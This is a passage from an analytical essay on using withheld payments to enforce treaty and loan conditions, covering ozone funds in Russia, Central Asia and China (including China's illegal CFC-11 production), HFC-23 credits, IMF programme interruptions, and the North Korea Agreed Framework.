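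In 1995 the treaty's technical experts expected market forces to end a third of the region's 1994 consumption without aid, and estimated that ending the rest would cost $265 million. The GEF spent about half that, and consumption still fell almost to zero. This rough comparison suggests that either the work was cheaper than the experts thought or more of it happened without aid.

The Russian refrigerator industry suggests that some of it did. The World Bank judged only one household refrigerator maker viable and funded its conversion. The few others that survived also gave up CFCs, using older technology and switching to HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer but which the treaty also phases out. So the grant seems to have paid for a better and more lasting conversion there, but it wasn't the only thing that could end the use of CFCs.

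### Separating the help from the threat

Even if the grants sped up the phase-out, that wouldn't show that the threat to stop them had any effect, because the same money paid for the new machines. A government may have complied because it feared losing its next payment, or because the grants made it able to comply. If payments had stopped and compliance had then collapsed, either explanation would have fit.

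In Kazakhstan, the GEF paid about 33 foam makers to replace CFCs with a process that used water. The firms had promised in writing to use only technology that did not harm the ozone layer. After the project ended, they still had the means to comply, but nobody could withhold anything from them any longer, and several switched to HCFCs because these made better insulation. This is what one would expect if the prospect of further help had been keeping the firms to their promise, though the case is small and a factory that cared about insulation might have switched during the project too.

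Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both received machines through the same UN agencies for repair firms to capture old CFCs from refrigerators. In Kazakhstan, only about 30 per cent of the roughly 700 firms that should have reported how much they captured did so, and most machines were little used after the project. In Uzbekistan, the firms' contracts required reports, and the ozone office took machines away from firms that used them badly and gave them to others. Firms there recorded capturing about 117 tonnes of CFCs. The risk of losing a machine may explain Uzbekistan's better results, but its stricter laws and more active inspectors may also explain them.

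A proper test would compare recipients who got the money whatever they did with recipients who got the same amount only if they complied. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of the condition, and a third group that received nothing would show the effect of the money. Governments are too few and too different for this, but the GEF could have tried it with the repair firms. It could have given every firm the same machines and promised each the same later payment, but required half of them to send in accurate reports before it paid them.

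The best available evidence on whether the threat of withholding money moved governments would come from payments that stopped or slowed for reasons unrelated to compliance. Examples include the GEF's freeze on new ozone approvals in 1995, which arose mainly from a quarrel over eligibility, and the long delays in Uzbekistan. If phase-outs slowed as much in these cases as when the payer was objecting to a breach, the money itself probably accounted for most of the effect. If governments moved faster only when payment depended on their own next step, the threat probably had some effect too. To tell, researchers would need the dates of each payment and each government action, and the evaluators found that only the World Bank could supply that kind of record.

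## Paid phase-outs and the secret production of CFC-11 in China

The GEF's evaluators lacked the records to match payments with results. The Multilateral Fund, the GEF's counterpart for developing countries, sets out in advance how payments depend on results. In a multi-year agreement, the Fund promises a country a total sum, divided into tranches, and the country accepts yearly limits on its use of certain chemicals. They also agree on a financial penalty for each kilogram over the limit.

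### What China agreed to

Under the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China could receive $270 million between 2011 and 2015 for cutting its use of HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes for CFCs. The limits in the table are in ODP tonnes, which are weighted for damage to the ozone layer. Each tranche came up for approval near the end of the year, and the last column shows which limits the Fund could check against a full year's figures by then.

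| Year | Limit (ODP tonnes) | Tranche | Limits the Fund could already check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | none | $127.0 million | none |
| 2012 | none | $32.9 million | none |
| 2013 | 18,865 | $37.8 million | none |
| 2014 | 18,865 | $32.4 million | 2013 |
| 2015 | 16,979 | $39.9 million | 2013 and 2014 |

The Fund's Executive Committee, the group of states that controls its money, set several conditions for releasing each tranche. China had to have stayed within every limit for which figures were due, and an independent body normally had to verify this. The government also had to confirm that it had a working system of licences and quotas. Where the money paid for converting factories, China had to submit a check on a random sample of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted that year. China also had to have spent more than a fifth of the previous tranche, so slow spending as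 well as cheating could delay payment.

If China missed a limit, it could not claim the next tranche until it had met its overdue obligations. The Committee could also deduct $160 for each ODP kilogram over the limit, about twice the average price the Fund was paying for the agreed reductions (roughly $80 a kilogram for about 3,386 tonnes). Exceeding the 2015 limit by 1 per cent could have cost China $27 million, a tenth of the whole grant.

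The timing made this penalty much weaker than it looks. Almost three quarters of the money was due before the Fund could check any yearly limit. Only the 2015 limit was set below the starting level, and the figures for that year would arrive after the last tranche was due. Even if the Committee had waited for them, an excess of 250 tonnes would have used up that whole tranche. Any further excess would have cost China nothing unless the Fund took the money from a later agreement. China had such an agreement at stake, because in 2013 the Fund promised it up to $385 million to end HCFC production and dismantle the plants, according to UN News in *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*.

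It is unclear how often the Committee has applied such clauses or how much it has deducted. Under the wording, the Committee "may" reduce the funding, and it discusses each case separately, so it is free to deduct nothing. It is also under pressure to spend, and every deduction would leave more money unspent. In a briefing to the Committee, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group that often exposes illegal trade in these chemicals, complained that the Fund was leaving too much of its budget unused and urged the Committee's members to be more ambitious about spending.

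### Finding the CFC-11

In an earlier agreement, in 1999, the Fund approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC plants over ten years, the environmental news site edie reported. UNEP put the first two tranches at $21.8 million. China, by then the world's largest producer, later announced that it had stopped making CFCs except for inhalers for asthma and similar diseases, according to Global Policy Forum. The treaty required all countries to end production by 2010, and officially they had.

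Scientists discovered the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the air. Manufacturers used the gas to make insulating foam, and it keeps leaking from old foam and equipment long after production ends. As these stocks run down, less should escape each year, and the atmospheric concentration should fall at least as fast as before. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline had slowed. At remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

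The slower fall could have had a natural cause, because changes in air circulation can delay the breakdown of CFC-11 in the stratosphere. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. Measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that this source was in eastern Asia. Every autumn since 2009, the levels there of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

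Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that CFC-11 emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but they could not account for all of it, because the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres did not widen in any simulation with constant emissions. Old foam was also an unlikely source, since the share of the gas escaping from it each year would have had to double in 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

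Montzka and colleagues could trace the gas only as far as eastern Asia. Other scientists later traced about half of the increase, and perhaps more, to China by modeling how winds carry gases, but the origin of the rest is less certain.

The increase began after 2012 and the article appeared in May 2018, so discovery took more than five years. If that were typical, the yearly chance of detection would be about 0.2, the value in the top row of the earlier table, where a modest payment was enough to deter cheating. But this breach was very large, and with a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes a year, the measurements would probably have missed a scheme producing 1,000 tonnes. They also could not identify a factory, and a fund would struggle to justify stopping a country's payments over emissions traced only to eastern Asia.

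### Who made it and why

EIA's investigators went to the foam makers and in 2018 identified eight companies in four provinces that used CFC-11, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. The *New York Times* corroborated the findings. EIA estimated that up to 70 per cent of China's rigid foam production used the chemical. That figure is much less certain than the existence of the trade, because it extrapolates from a few companies and their contacts. EIA's investigators had found 18 companies by the time it published *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*.

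The same article puts illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, three to five times the increase in emissions. Both figures could be right, because foam traps much of the gas and releases it over many years. If so, much of the damage is still to come.

EIA told the treaty's parties in July 2018 that foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. The main legal alternative, HCFC-141b, was also becoming harder to get. Some manufacturers told the *New York Times* that short supplies and rising prices had driven them to buy from illegal producers, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

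The Fund was paying China to make HCFC-141b scarcer. Under the 2011–2015 agreement, the limit for polyurethane foam fell by about 17 per cent in 2015. The agreement did not list CFC-11, so a factory that secretly switched to it from HCFC-141b reduced China's recorded use of HCFCs and brought the country closer to its target. Emissions were already rising before the 2015 cut, so the cut can't have started the illegal trade, but it may have helped sustain it. A fund that pays to phase out one chemical at a time needs to check what replaces each one.

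The agreement's independent verification would not have caught the switch either. Officials calculated national consumption from production data and government records of imports and exports, none of which would include a hidden plant's output. The World Bank chose the verifier after consulting China. The Bank managed the $73 million foam programme and was due about $5.3 million in fees for it. Even a verifier with no ties to the Bank or China would have missed the CFC-11 if it had looked only at official figures for HCFCs.

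### What China and the Fund did

China had found some illegal activity before the scientists published. Between 2010 and mid-2018, officials uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances, 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale, China Daily reported. Fourteen of the cases involved a total of 84 tonnes of CFC-11, about 0.2 per cent of EIA's lowest estimate for a single year's production.

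After the exposure, the government cracked down on illegal producers and began planning a network of air-monitoring stations. EIA reported that in the first prosecution, the authorities fined a company 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and confiscated another 1.4 million yuan in profits. If the confiscated sum was everything the company had gained, the fine left it only 700,000 yuan worse off than if it had never cheated. Under those penalties, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two in three. China's record of detection suggests that the chance was far lower, so fines on this scale could deter few firms by themselves.

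The government has since targeted the supply chain. Its plan for 2025 to 2030 requires every vendor of these chemicals to register and online platforms to block unauthorised sales, according to Climate Cooperation China. The plan also bans HCFC-141b in foam from mid-2026. Registration should make illegal sellers easier to spot. The ban stops foam makers from claiming to use HCFC-141b legally, but it could also push some of them back to CFC-11 if the newer substitutes are expensive.

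In 2018, the treaty's parties adopted a decision on the unexpected emissions, according to UNEP's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Fund's Executive Committee reviewed its conditions for releasing tranches, the duties of the agencies that manage projects, and the consequences for countries that break their agreements. The Committee also considered how to strengthen monitoring, verification and licensing.

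It is unclear whether the Fund withheld or recovered any money over CFC-11. The ten-year programme to close the CFC plants had ended by the time emissions rose, and the penalty clause in the 2011–2015 agreement covered only HCFCs. The Committee would therefore have needed a new decision to withhold HCFC money over CFC-11, and doing so would have put the HCFC phase-out at risk to punish a failure in the CFC phase-out.

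EIA (2021) reported that by July 2021 atmospheric measurements showed CFC-11 declining again, although nobody yet knew the full scale of the illegal production. China's crackdown is the most likely reason for the decline. Chayes and Chayes could cite this as a case in which exposure was enough, since the government acted within months of being embarrassed. But China was also expecting hundreds of millions of dollars from the Fund for its HCFC plants, and its officials could see that this money might be at risk even without a formal threat.

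### The state is paid, the firm cheats

The national government seems to have had little to gain from illegal CFC-11. The profits went to small manufacturers, and the scandal damaged China's standing in a treaty that was paying it well. In the earlier model, the government's gain G was close to zero, so almost any payment should have been enough to make it comply. The breach still happened because the people who made and bought the chemical received nothing for complying and had no payment to lose. Matz had noted years earlier that incentives in environmental law rely heavily on the economic decisions private individuals make within a framework the state provides.

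Payments can still influence how hard a government looks for illegal production, because inspectors, laboratories and customs checks cost money and annoy local industry. China might have searched harder if a large payment had depended on finding illegal plants. But a fund that cuts payments whenever illegal production is found also gives the government a reason not to report it. China's 14 CFC-11 cases would then have counted against it, while a government that never looked would have had no cases to count. A better rule would deduct money only for plants that outsiders find first, and not for those that the government discovers, closes and reports. The 2011–2015 agreement did not distinguish between the two.

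The penalty would also have been too large for the Fund to collect. At $160 a kilogram, the penalty for 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would have been about $2.1 billion a year, nearly eight times the value of the entire HCFC agreement.

Paying firms directly works better when the fund knows who they are. It worked with the seven Russian producers, which got most of their compensation after closing. But it can't influence a producer who sets up in secret afterwards, and it may even help that producer, since closing the legal plants removes the competition.

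### Paying plants to destroy a waste gas

The HFC-23 case shows the opposite danger, that a payment can reach the right firm and give it a reason to pollute more. HFC-23, a by-product of making the common refrigerant HCFC-22, does not harm the ozone layer but is an extremely strong greenhouse gas. Figures in *China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, from the Chinese environment ministry's treaty office (FECO), imply that one tonne warms the climate as much as about 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

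Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the UN climate regime, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas and sell them to buyers in rich countries. If a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide sold for $5, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would earn $74,000. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 200 tonnes of waste gas could collect $14.8 million. If it ran the process less carefully and made 300 tonnes of waste gas, it could collect $22.2 million. It could also make refrigerant that nobody needed in order to have more waste gas to destroy.

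Some plants appear to have done this, making more waste per tonne of refrigerant when the waste earned credits. Measurements of the atmosphere can't show how common this was, because gas that a plant makes and then burns never reaches the air. An investigator needs the plant's production records from before, during and after the payments. A payer can remove much of the incentive by crediting waste only up to a low, fixed rate per tonne of refrigerant, and only for a fixed amount of refrigerant, because a plant then earns nothing for exceeding either limit.

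The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped funding the programme in 2013, and the price of the credits collapsed. Global emissions of HFC-23 soon exceeded their level before the CDM, according to Inside Climate News in *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*, which suggests that many producers may have begun venting the gas once nobody paid them to destroy it. This case is close to the test that the GEF's records could not provide, because the money stopped for a reason other than a plant breaking its promises. The rise in emissions suggests that the payments had been holding them down, at least in part, until the money stopped, although growing production of refrigerant could also have contributed.

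Governments then began to replace the payments with obligations. In 2015 China required companies building new HCFC-22 plants to control their HFC-23, and it offered existing producers money to destroy theirs. FECO reports that Chinese plants destroyed 65,300 tonnes with state funds from 2014 to 2019. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, has required plants to destroy the gas as far as practicable. The amendment took effect for China in September 2021.

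A duty to destroy the gas gives plants no reason to make more of it, but it does give them a reason to release the gas and claim they destroyed it, because that saves the cost of burning it. In November 2025 the parties were still discussing discrepancies between the HFC emissions countries reported and those scientists measured in the air, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

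## What statistical studies of IMF lending show about enforcement

The payment records of the ozone funds contain too little data for a statistical study of enforcement. The IMF has made hundreds of conditional loans, and researchers can work out from its documents when each payment was due and whether it came.

The IMF lends this money, however, so a government that is refused 100 million dollars loses less than it would if it were refused a treaty grant of that size, which it would never have had to repay. If the IMF charges three percentage points less than other lenders for five years, the loan saves the government 15 million dollars in interest. But most borrowers are in a crisis, and some can't borrow elsewhere at any interest rate, so the loan may be worth far more to them than the interest it saves.

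### How a programme stops and restarts

The IMF reviews its standard short loan every three months and a common longer loan every six months. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021), in *Unimplementable by design*, call prior actions and performance criteria binding, because the IMF can't complete a review until the government meets them or the Board waives them. Structural benchmarks are not binding, and IMF staff decide whether the government has made enough progress on them.

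In a programme interruption, payments stop because a review was not completed. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis count an interruption when a review is more than 90 days late for the short loans or 180 days late for the longer ones. They call it temporary if the programme later resumes and permanent if the review never takes place. Their second article, *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, covers six more years.

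| | 1980–2009 | 1980–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 668 | 763 |
| Interrupted at least once | 371 (56%) | 512 (67%) |
| Never resumed | 241 (36%) | 291 (38%) |

The second count has 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions, so the researchers must also have reclassified some of the older programmes. The share that never resumed hardly changed, so it is the more reliable figure.

Even a permanent interruption ends only one loan. Over the 35 years, the average borrower had six programmes, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. A government that loses the rest of one loan can therefore expect to negotiate another. It risks much less than it would if payments stopped permanently, as the earlier model assumes.

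### Patrons and shorter suspensions

Critics who think the IMF enforces its conditions too weakly disagree about why. The economist Roland Vaubel blamed the staff, who justify their budget by lending and so have little reason to refuse loans. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, blamed the rich countries that supply most of the money. They want the IMF to be strict in general, but intervene when it is strict with a country they care about. Enforcement should therefore be weakest for the countries that matter most to the rich members if Stone is right, but firmest for those countries if Vaubel is right, because the rich members will be watching how the staff treat them.

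To test this, Stone collected monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He argues that the IMF usually withholds a loan installment automatically, without Board discussion, when a country misses its targets, and that politics matters more later, when the Board has to approve new payments and can soften the conditions. He therefore measured enforcement by how many months a country lost access to IMF money after it went off track. He then estimated how ties to the United States, France and Britain affected that period, controlling for economic conditions and domestic politics.

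| Tie to a rich country | Effect on the suspension, best estimate | Range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid in Africa, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Member of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Member of the Commonwealth, which links Britain with its former colonies | About a year shorter | 2 weeks to 2 years shorter |
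| Votes most like France at the United Nations, compared with least | – | More than 7 months shorter |

These are large effects, but the first depends heavily on Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in US aid early in the decade, while the African average was $32 million. A more typical difference in aid, one standard deviation, shortened a suspension by between less than one month and three and a half months. Some other ties, including French aid, British aid, trade and voting with the United States, made no clear difference.

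The results still fit Stone's explanation better than Vaubel's. Falling currency reserves made a suspension more likely but did not affect how long it lasted. A country's size, measured by its financial stake in the IMF, made no difference either. Members of the CFA zone and the Commonwealth had their suspensions lifted sooner. Better economic management is an unlikely reason, because it should also have let them go longer without a suspension, and they did not.

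Short suspensions make a threat much weaker. In the earlier model, with a yearly chance of discovery of 0.2 and a patient government, a two-year suspension required a yearly payment of 2.9 times the gain from cheating. If the suspension costs the state only half of one year's payment, the payment has to be about 11 times the gain. If the payer later hands over the missed money too, the state loses only the time it spent waiting, and the payment has to be more than 100 times the gain. (A government in a financial crisis would mind waiting far more than this calculation assumes.)

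Stone's theory also predicts that protected countries will break their conditions more often, because they have less to fear. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. With 95 per cent confidence, a country that received no US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its highest. The results for ties to France pointed in the same direction but could be due to chance. Commonwealth membership had no clear effect. Large amounts of US aid may also have made economic policy worse in some other way, though Stone replies that aid from other rich countries did not have this effect.

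He found that cabinet governments with an IMF programme in good standing lasted longer, by more than a year on the best estimate and by at least four months with 95 per cent confidence. If the programme caused this, ministers have a personal reason to keep receiving the money, although stable governments may also find it easier to get a programme. He also found that governments that were likely to fall stayed suspended longer, which fits the earlier point about impatient governments.

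Stone also looked at the most serious argument for leniency, that stopping the money may lead to violent upheaval. He found no sign that coups were more likely when a country had no IMF programme in good standing. But coups are rare and hard to predict, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

### Russia and the post-communist countries

Two years earlier, Stone's *Lending Credibility* had applied the same idea to 26 post-communist countries, using monthly data from the 1990s. It combined the statistics with a formal model and case studies of Poland, Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria that drew on interviews with negotiators and officials.

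In his model, the IMF wants a reputation for enforcing its conditions, but refusing a loan also harms its interests, and the harm is greater when the borrower is more important. It therefore punishes important countries lightly, and because they know this, they break their promises more often. Both the IMF and these countries would be better off if the IMF could commit in advance to treating all borrowers alike, because the important ones could then make believable promises about their own policies. This is a version of the Samaritan's dilemma, except that the IMF relents for strategic reasons.

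The data matched the model. Large countries and those that received a lot of US aid had shorter but more frequent suspensions, and less stable economic policies. Stone found that the IMF substantially influenced policy in small countries without American backing. Size had no such effect in Africa, perhaps because even the larger African economies mattered little to the world's financial system.

Russia was the clearest case of protection. The IMF approved six loans for it between 1992 and 1999. Stone writes that the United States, whose main goal in the region was a stable Russian democracy and market economy, kept shielding Russia from the IMF's conditions and won some short-term concessions in return. In his view, the leniency slowed Russia's reforms and so damaged the democracy it was meant to protect. One country's history can't show what a stricter IMF would have achieved, and strict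 enforcement might have brought down the reformers. But it does show that the United States, the IMF's most powerful member, had aims in Russia other than enforcing loan conditions in the same years that the GEF was deciding whether to release the Russian ozone grants.

Stone's measure of influence, US aid, also has a weakness in both studies. The United States did not give aid at random, and may have given more to countries with dangerous neighbours or fragile governments, which might have had erratic policies and irregular IMF programmes anyway. A better test would use influence that varies for reasons unrelated to the economy. A temporary seat on the UN Security Council comes closer to this, because the seats rotate. Reinsberg and colleagues included it in both of their studies and found no clear effect on interruptions. But they measured whether programmes stopped, not how long they stayed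 stopped, and Stone found his strongest results in the length of suspensions.

### Too many conditions, or too little will

A programme may also fail because nobody could have carried it out. Reinsberg and colleagues think this is common, and they attribute it to bargaining between the IMF's departments. The department responsible for a region drafts the programme, then departments responsible for subjects such as lending policy add conditions. The regional staff usually give way, because taking a dispute to senior management harms their reputation, whereas a programme that later fails does them little harm. Governments sign because they need the money and expect waivers. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later said that "nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises."

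The rival explanation is that governments fail because they lack the will to reform or can't overcome opposition at home. The economists David Dollar and Jakob Svensson argued this about World Bank loans, and Anna Ivanova and other IMF researchers argued something similar about the IMF. An older IMF study by Mauro Mecagni, which Reinsberg and colleagues discuss, also suggests causes other than programme design. He examined 51 interruptions in 36 programmes between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases the government had not kept to its policies, which Mecagni attributed to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters. In ten the government had broken down, and in eight the two sides disagreed about future reforms.

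Reinsberg and colleagues first compared programmes directly and found that those with more binding conditions in their first year were more likely to end in a permanent interruption, after allowing for economic shocks, elections, civil war and several other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions raised the likelihood by at least 2.4 per cent. They found no clear effect of domestic politics or the borrower's ties to powerful states.

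This comparison could mislead, because the IMF may impose more conditions on governments whose commitment it doubts. If their programmes then failed for lack of commitment, the conditions would appear to be the cause. The researchers therefore looked for differences in the number of conditions that were unrelated to a government's current attitude. They predicted each programme's number of conditions from the number of countries borrowing from the IMF that year, combined with the number of conditions the country usually received. They then tested whether the predicted number was related to failure. With this method, the estimated effect rose to at least 11.5 per cent.

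The method strengthens their case but can't settle the matter. Many countries turn to the IMF at once when the world economy does badly, and those that usually receive many conditions may suffer most in such years. The indicators of domestic politics, such as democracy and the number of parties able to block a law, are also poor measures of whether a finance minister wants to carry out a reform. And whether a programme is too ambitious depends on what the government is willing and able to do, so both explanations may be partly right.

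Their second article shows that structural conditions, which require particular reforms, made interruptions more likely, while stabilisation conditions, which set numerical targets for things like the budget deficit, had no clear effect. Reinsberg and colleagues estimate that the chance of an interruption rose from 40 per cent for a programme with no binding structural conditions to 89 per cent for one with 43, the highest number in their data. Programmes that required governments to privatise companies, free prices or reform the public sector were especially likely to be interrupted.

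They give two plausible reasons. First, a government can choose how to meet a numerical target and can reverse a spending cut later, but it can't easily undo a privatisation. Second, structural reforms concentrate losses on groups that can resist, such as civil servants and protected firms. The ozone treaty's yearly limits resemble numerical targets because each country decides how to meet them, but closing a factory resembles a structural reform.

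Their findings partly agree with Stone's account. They found a link between the number of conditions and failure only for ordinary loans, not for loans the IMF had approved unusually fast. They treat fast approval as a sign that the borrower was important, and they suspect that IMF management and powerful members rescue important borrowers that miss their conditions, for instance with waivers, so that they keep the money. Ordinary borrowers face a long list of conditions and a real risk of losing the money.

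### The record since 2009

After 2009 the IMF stopped using structural performance criteria, so a missed reform no longer blocked a review unless it was also a prior action. This might have reduced interruptions, but the change in how Reinsberg and colleagues classified programmes makes it hard to tell from their totals. They report that the total number of structural conditions fell at first but had returned to its mid-2000s level by 2014.

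*Conditionality and design of IMF-supported programmes* (2019), by a task force of European central bankers, reviewed IMF loans from 2008 to 2018, excluding the cheap loans for the poorest countries. Exceptionally large loans came with more conditions and more prior actions, and their borrowers complied somewhat less than others. The long lists of conditions may have caused the lower compliance, but these countries also had the deepest problems. Very few four-year programmes ended successfully, and countries that kept returning to the IMF did particularly badly. In most cases the IMF's forecasts of growth and debt had been too optimistic.

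In the IMF's 2018 review of its conditions, which Reinsberg and colleagues cite, the Board said that programmes tended to underestimate political difficulties and called for more realistic timetables. The recent decisions on Guinea-Bissau and Pakistan show that the Board still uses both waivers and prior actions. But the data in these studies end in 2018 at the latest, so the interruption rates may not hold for the pandemic or the years since.

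### What an interruption costs

A government that loses an instalment of an IMF loan may also lose the confidence of other lenders. IMF loans rarely cover everything a country needs, and investors may treat a programme in good standing as a sign that the government's policies are sound. When the IMF stops paying, these investors may charge higher interest or stop lending too.

Reinsberg and colleagues tested this with the credit ratings that banks and other large investors give to countries. After a permanent interruption, a country's rating fell by up to 1.77 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Temporary interruptions had no clear effect. In monthly data on 30 emerging economies, they also found that the extra interest governments pay compared with the United States rose just after an interruption. This result was only weakly significant, and the effect soon faded, even for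 permanent interruptions.

Investors may have been reacting to the bad news that caused the interruption. A government whose finances deteriorate will miss its targets, and its rating would probably fall even if the IMF kept paying. Reinsberg and colleagues allowed for the country's rating at the start of the programme, but that rating can't capture what happened afterwards. Earlier studies they cite reach different conclusions. One, by Martin Edwards, covered 106 developing countries and found that foreign investors bought fewer shares and bonds after a suspension. Another, by Graham Bird and Dane Rowlands, found no clear effect on capital flows.

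If the effect is real, a withheld tranche can cost a government more than its face value. Suppose a country loses a tranche of 100 million dollars and soon afterwards sells 10 billion dollars of five-year bonds. If the interruption adds a quarter of a percentage point to the interest rate on those bonds, the country pays an extra 25 million a year, or 125 million over their life. But only a government that borrows heavily from private lenders, and has to do so while they are still worried, would face such a large added cost. Many of the IMF's poorest borrowers sell few bonds abroad, and a short-lived rise in interest rates would hardly affect a country that can wait a few months to borrow.

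The reaction of private lenders may also weaken later threats. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a trap in which an interruption makes private loans more expensive, which pushes the country back to the IMF, which then imposes another long list of conditions. They did not directly test the last steps of this sequence. If they are right, the IMF ends up lending again to governments whose programmes it stopped, and those governments learn that they can survive an interruption.

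### Why interruptions don't measure deterrence

The figure of 56 or 67 per cent can't show that the IMF is strict or that its threats fail. Imagine two funds that each pay 100 states, all of which would gain from breaking a condition. The first fund's threat deters 90 states. The other ten break the condition, and the fund stops paying nine of them. The second fund's threat deters nobody, so all 100 states break the condition, and the fund excuses 91 and stops paying nine. Both funds have an interruption rate of 9 per cent, although only the first has an effective threat.

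The data can't distinguish a government that considered missing a target and decided against it from one that never considered it. Waivers also hide some of the breaches that did happen. Some interruptions have nothing to do with a breach, and Reinsberg and colleagues acknowledge that administrative delays and changes of leadership can hold up a review.

In Stone's theory, protected countries have more interruptions because the threat against them is weaker. Fewer interruptions could therefore mean either that a payer's threats have become more credible or that it has started granting more waivers.

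The countries that borrow are also not typical, because they come to the IMF when they are short of money. This makes them more likely to miss targets and more anxious about losing the loan. Governments that would never accept the conditions may stay away, and the European task force notes that some avoid or delay asking for help because of the stigma. The studies therefore describe how the IMF's threats work on governments that needed its money badly enough to sign, and provide little evidence about how a similar threat would work on a government that didn't need the money.

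*Lending Credibility* comes closest to measuring deterrence. It compares the policies of countries that the IMF could credibly punish with those of countries that it could not. Because it looks at what governments did, the comparison does not depend on counting breaches, but it is only as reliable as Stone's measures of size and American support.

### What carries over to a treaty fund

Stone's main finding probably applies to any fund run by states, whether it makes loans or grants, because it results from the political interests of the governments that provide the money. A government that needs an ally for a military base or a vote will be tempted to excuse that ally's breach. The temptation may be weaker in a treaty fund, because a breach can directly harm the other members, while a badly run budget mostly harms the country itself. But it may be stronger if the offender is powerful enough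 to threaten to leave the treaty.

His work also suggests that stopping payments automatically is not enough. The IMF's payments already stop more or less automatically, and states use their influence when the Board decides whether to resume them. A treaty fund would need an equally firm rule for resuming payments, such as requiring full correction of the breach followed by a fixed period without payment. The 1995 decision on Russia's ozone grants contained no such rule.

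Stone recommends making the IMF independent of its members, much as many countries have made their central banks independent of politicians. But Reinsberg and colleagues describe IMF staff who add too many conditions when nobody supervises them closely. A treaty fund could deal with both problems if its members agreed on a few measurable conditions at the start and an independent body decided whether a state had met them and when payments could resume.

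The effect on private lenders carries over much less well. Investors care about IMF programmes because the conditions concern a government's ability to pay its debts. They would have little reason to charge a country higher interest for breaking a rule about chemicals or weapons, unless they expected sanctions to follow. The designers of a treaty fund should therefore assume that a withheld payment costs the state only its face value.

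The IMF's interruption rate doesn't apply to a fund that makes grants either, because such a fund has no loans to recover. As a creditor, the IMF has a reason to demand reforms that help a country repay, but also a reason to keep lending to a country that might otherwise default.

The largest gap in these studies concerns detection. IMF conditions mostly deal with budgets, reserves and laws, on which governments have to report. Some governments have cheated, and Stone describes elaborate frauds with IMF money in the post-communist countries. But the IMF usually knows whether a privatisation law has passed without having to search for evidence. The studies therefore help estimate q in the earlier model, the chance that the payer acts on a breach it has discovered, but they give no basis for estimating p, the chance of discovering a breach that a government is trying to hide.

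## Payments withheld in high-stakes disputes: North Korea, Poland and Hungary

Unlike most IMF borrowers, North Korea could hide a breach, and it badly wanted the nuclear weapons it was supposed to forgo. For eight years, foreign governments paid it not to pursue them.

### Oil and reactors for a freeze

In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme. It would keep a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon shut, abandon two larger reactors under construction and close the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. It also promised to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, eventually account for all its nuclear material, and then to dismantle the reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*.

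In return, the United States would arrange for two new 1,000-megawatt reactors, of a type less useful for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was finished, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, with 50,000 tons due in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). A consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), handled both the oil and the reactors. Japan and South Korea financed most of the reactor project, and the United States helped pay for the oil (NTI, *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*).

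A fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists (1996) explains that the oil was officially compensation for the electricity that all three old reactors would have produced. The amounts roughly match. Burned in an ordinary power station, 500,000 tons yields about 1.9 terawatt-hours, which the three reactors together could have generated by running a little over 80 per cent of the time. But only the smallest had ever run, so the deal left North Korea better off than it had been in 1994 and gave it something to lose.

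IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and could see that the reactor was off and the used fuel was still in storage. They had no right to search the rest of the country. Fuller inspections would begin only when much of the first new reactor was complete, but before North Korea received the reactor's key nuclear parts. Inspectors were therefore almost certain to detect plutonium work at Yongbyon, but much less likely to detect anything elsewhere.

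### Late reactors and a hidden programme

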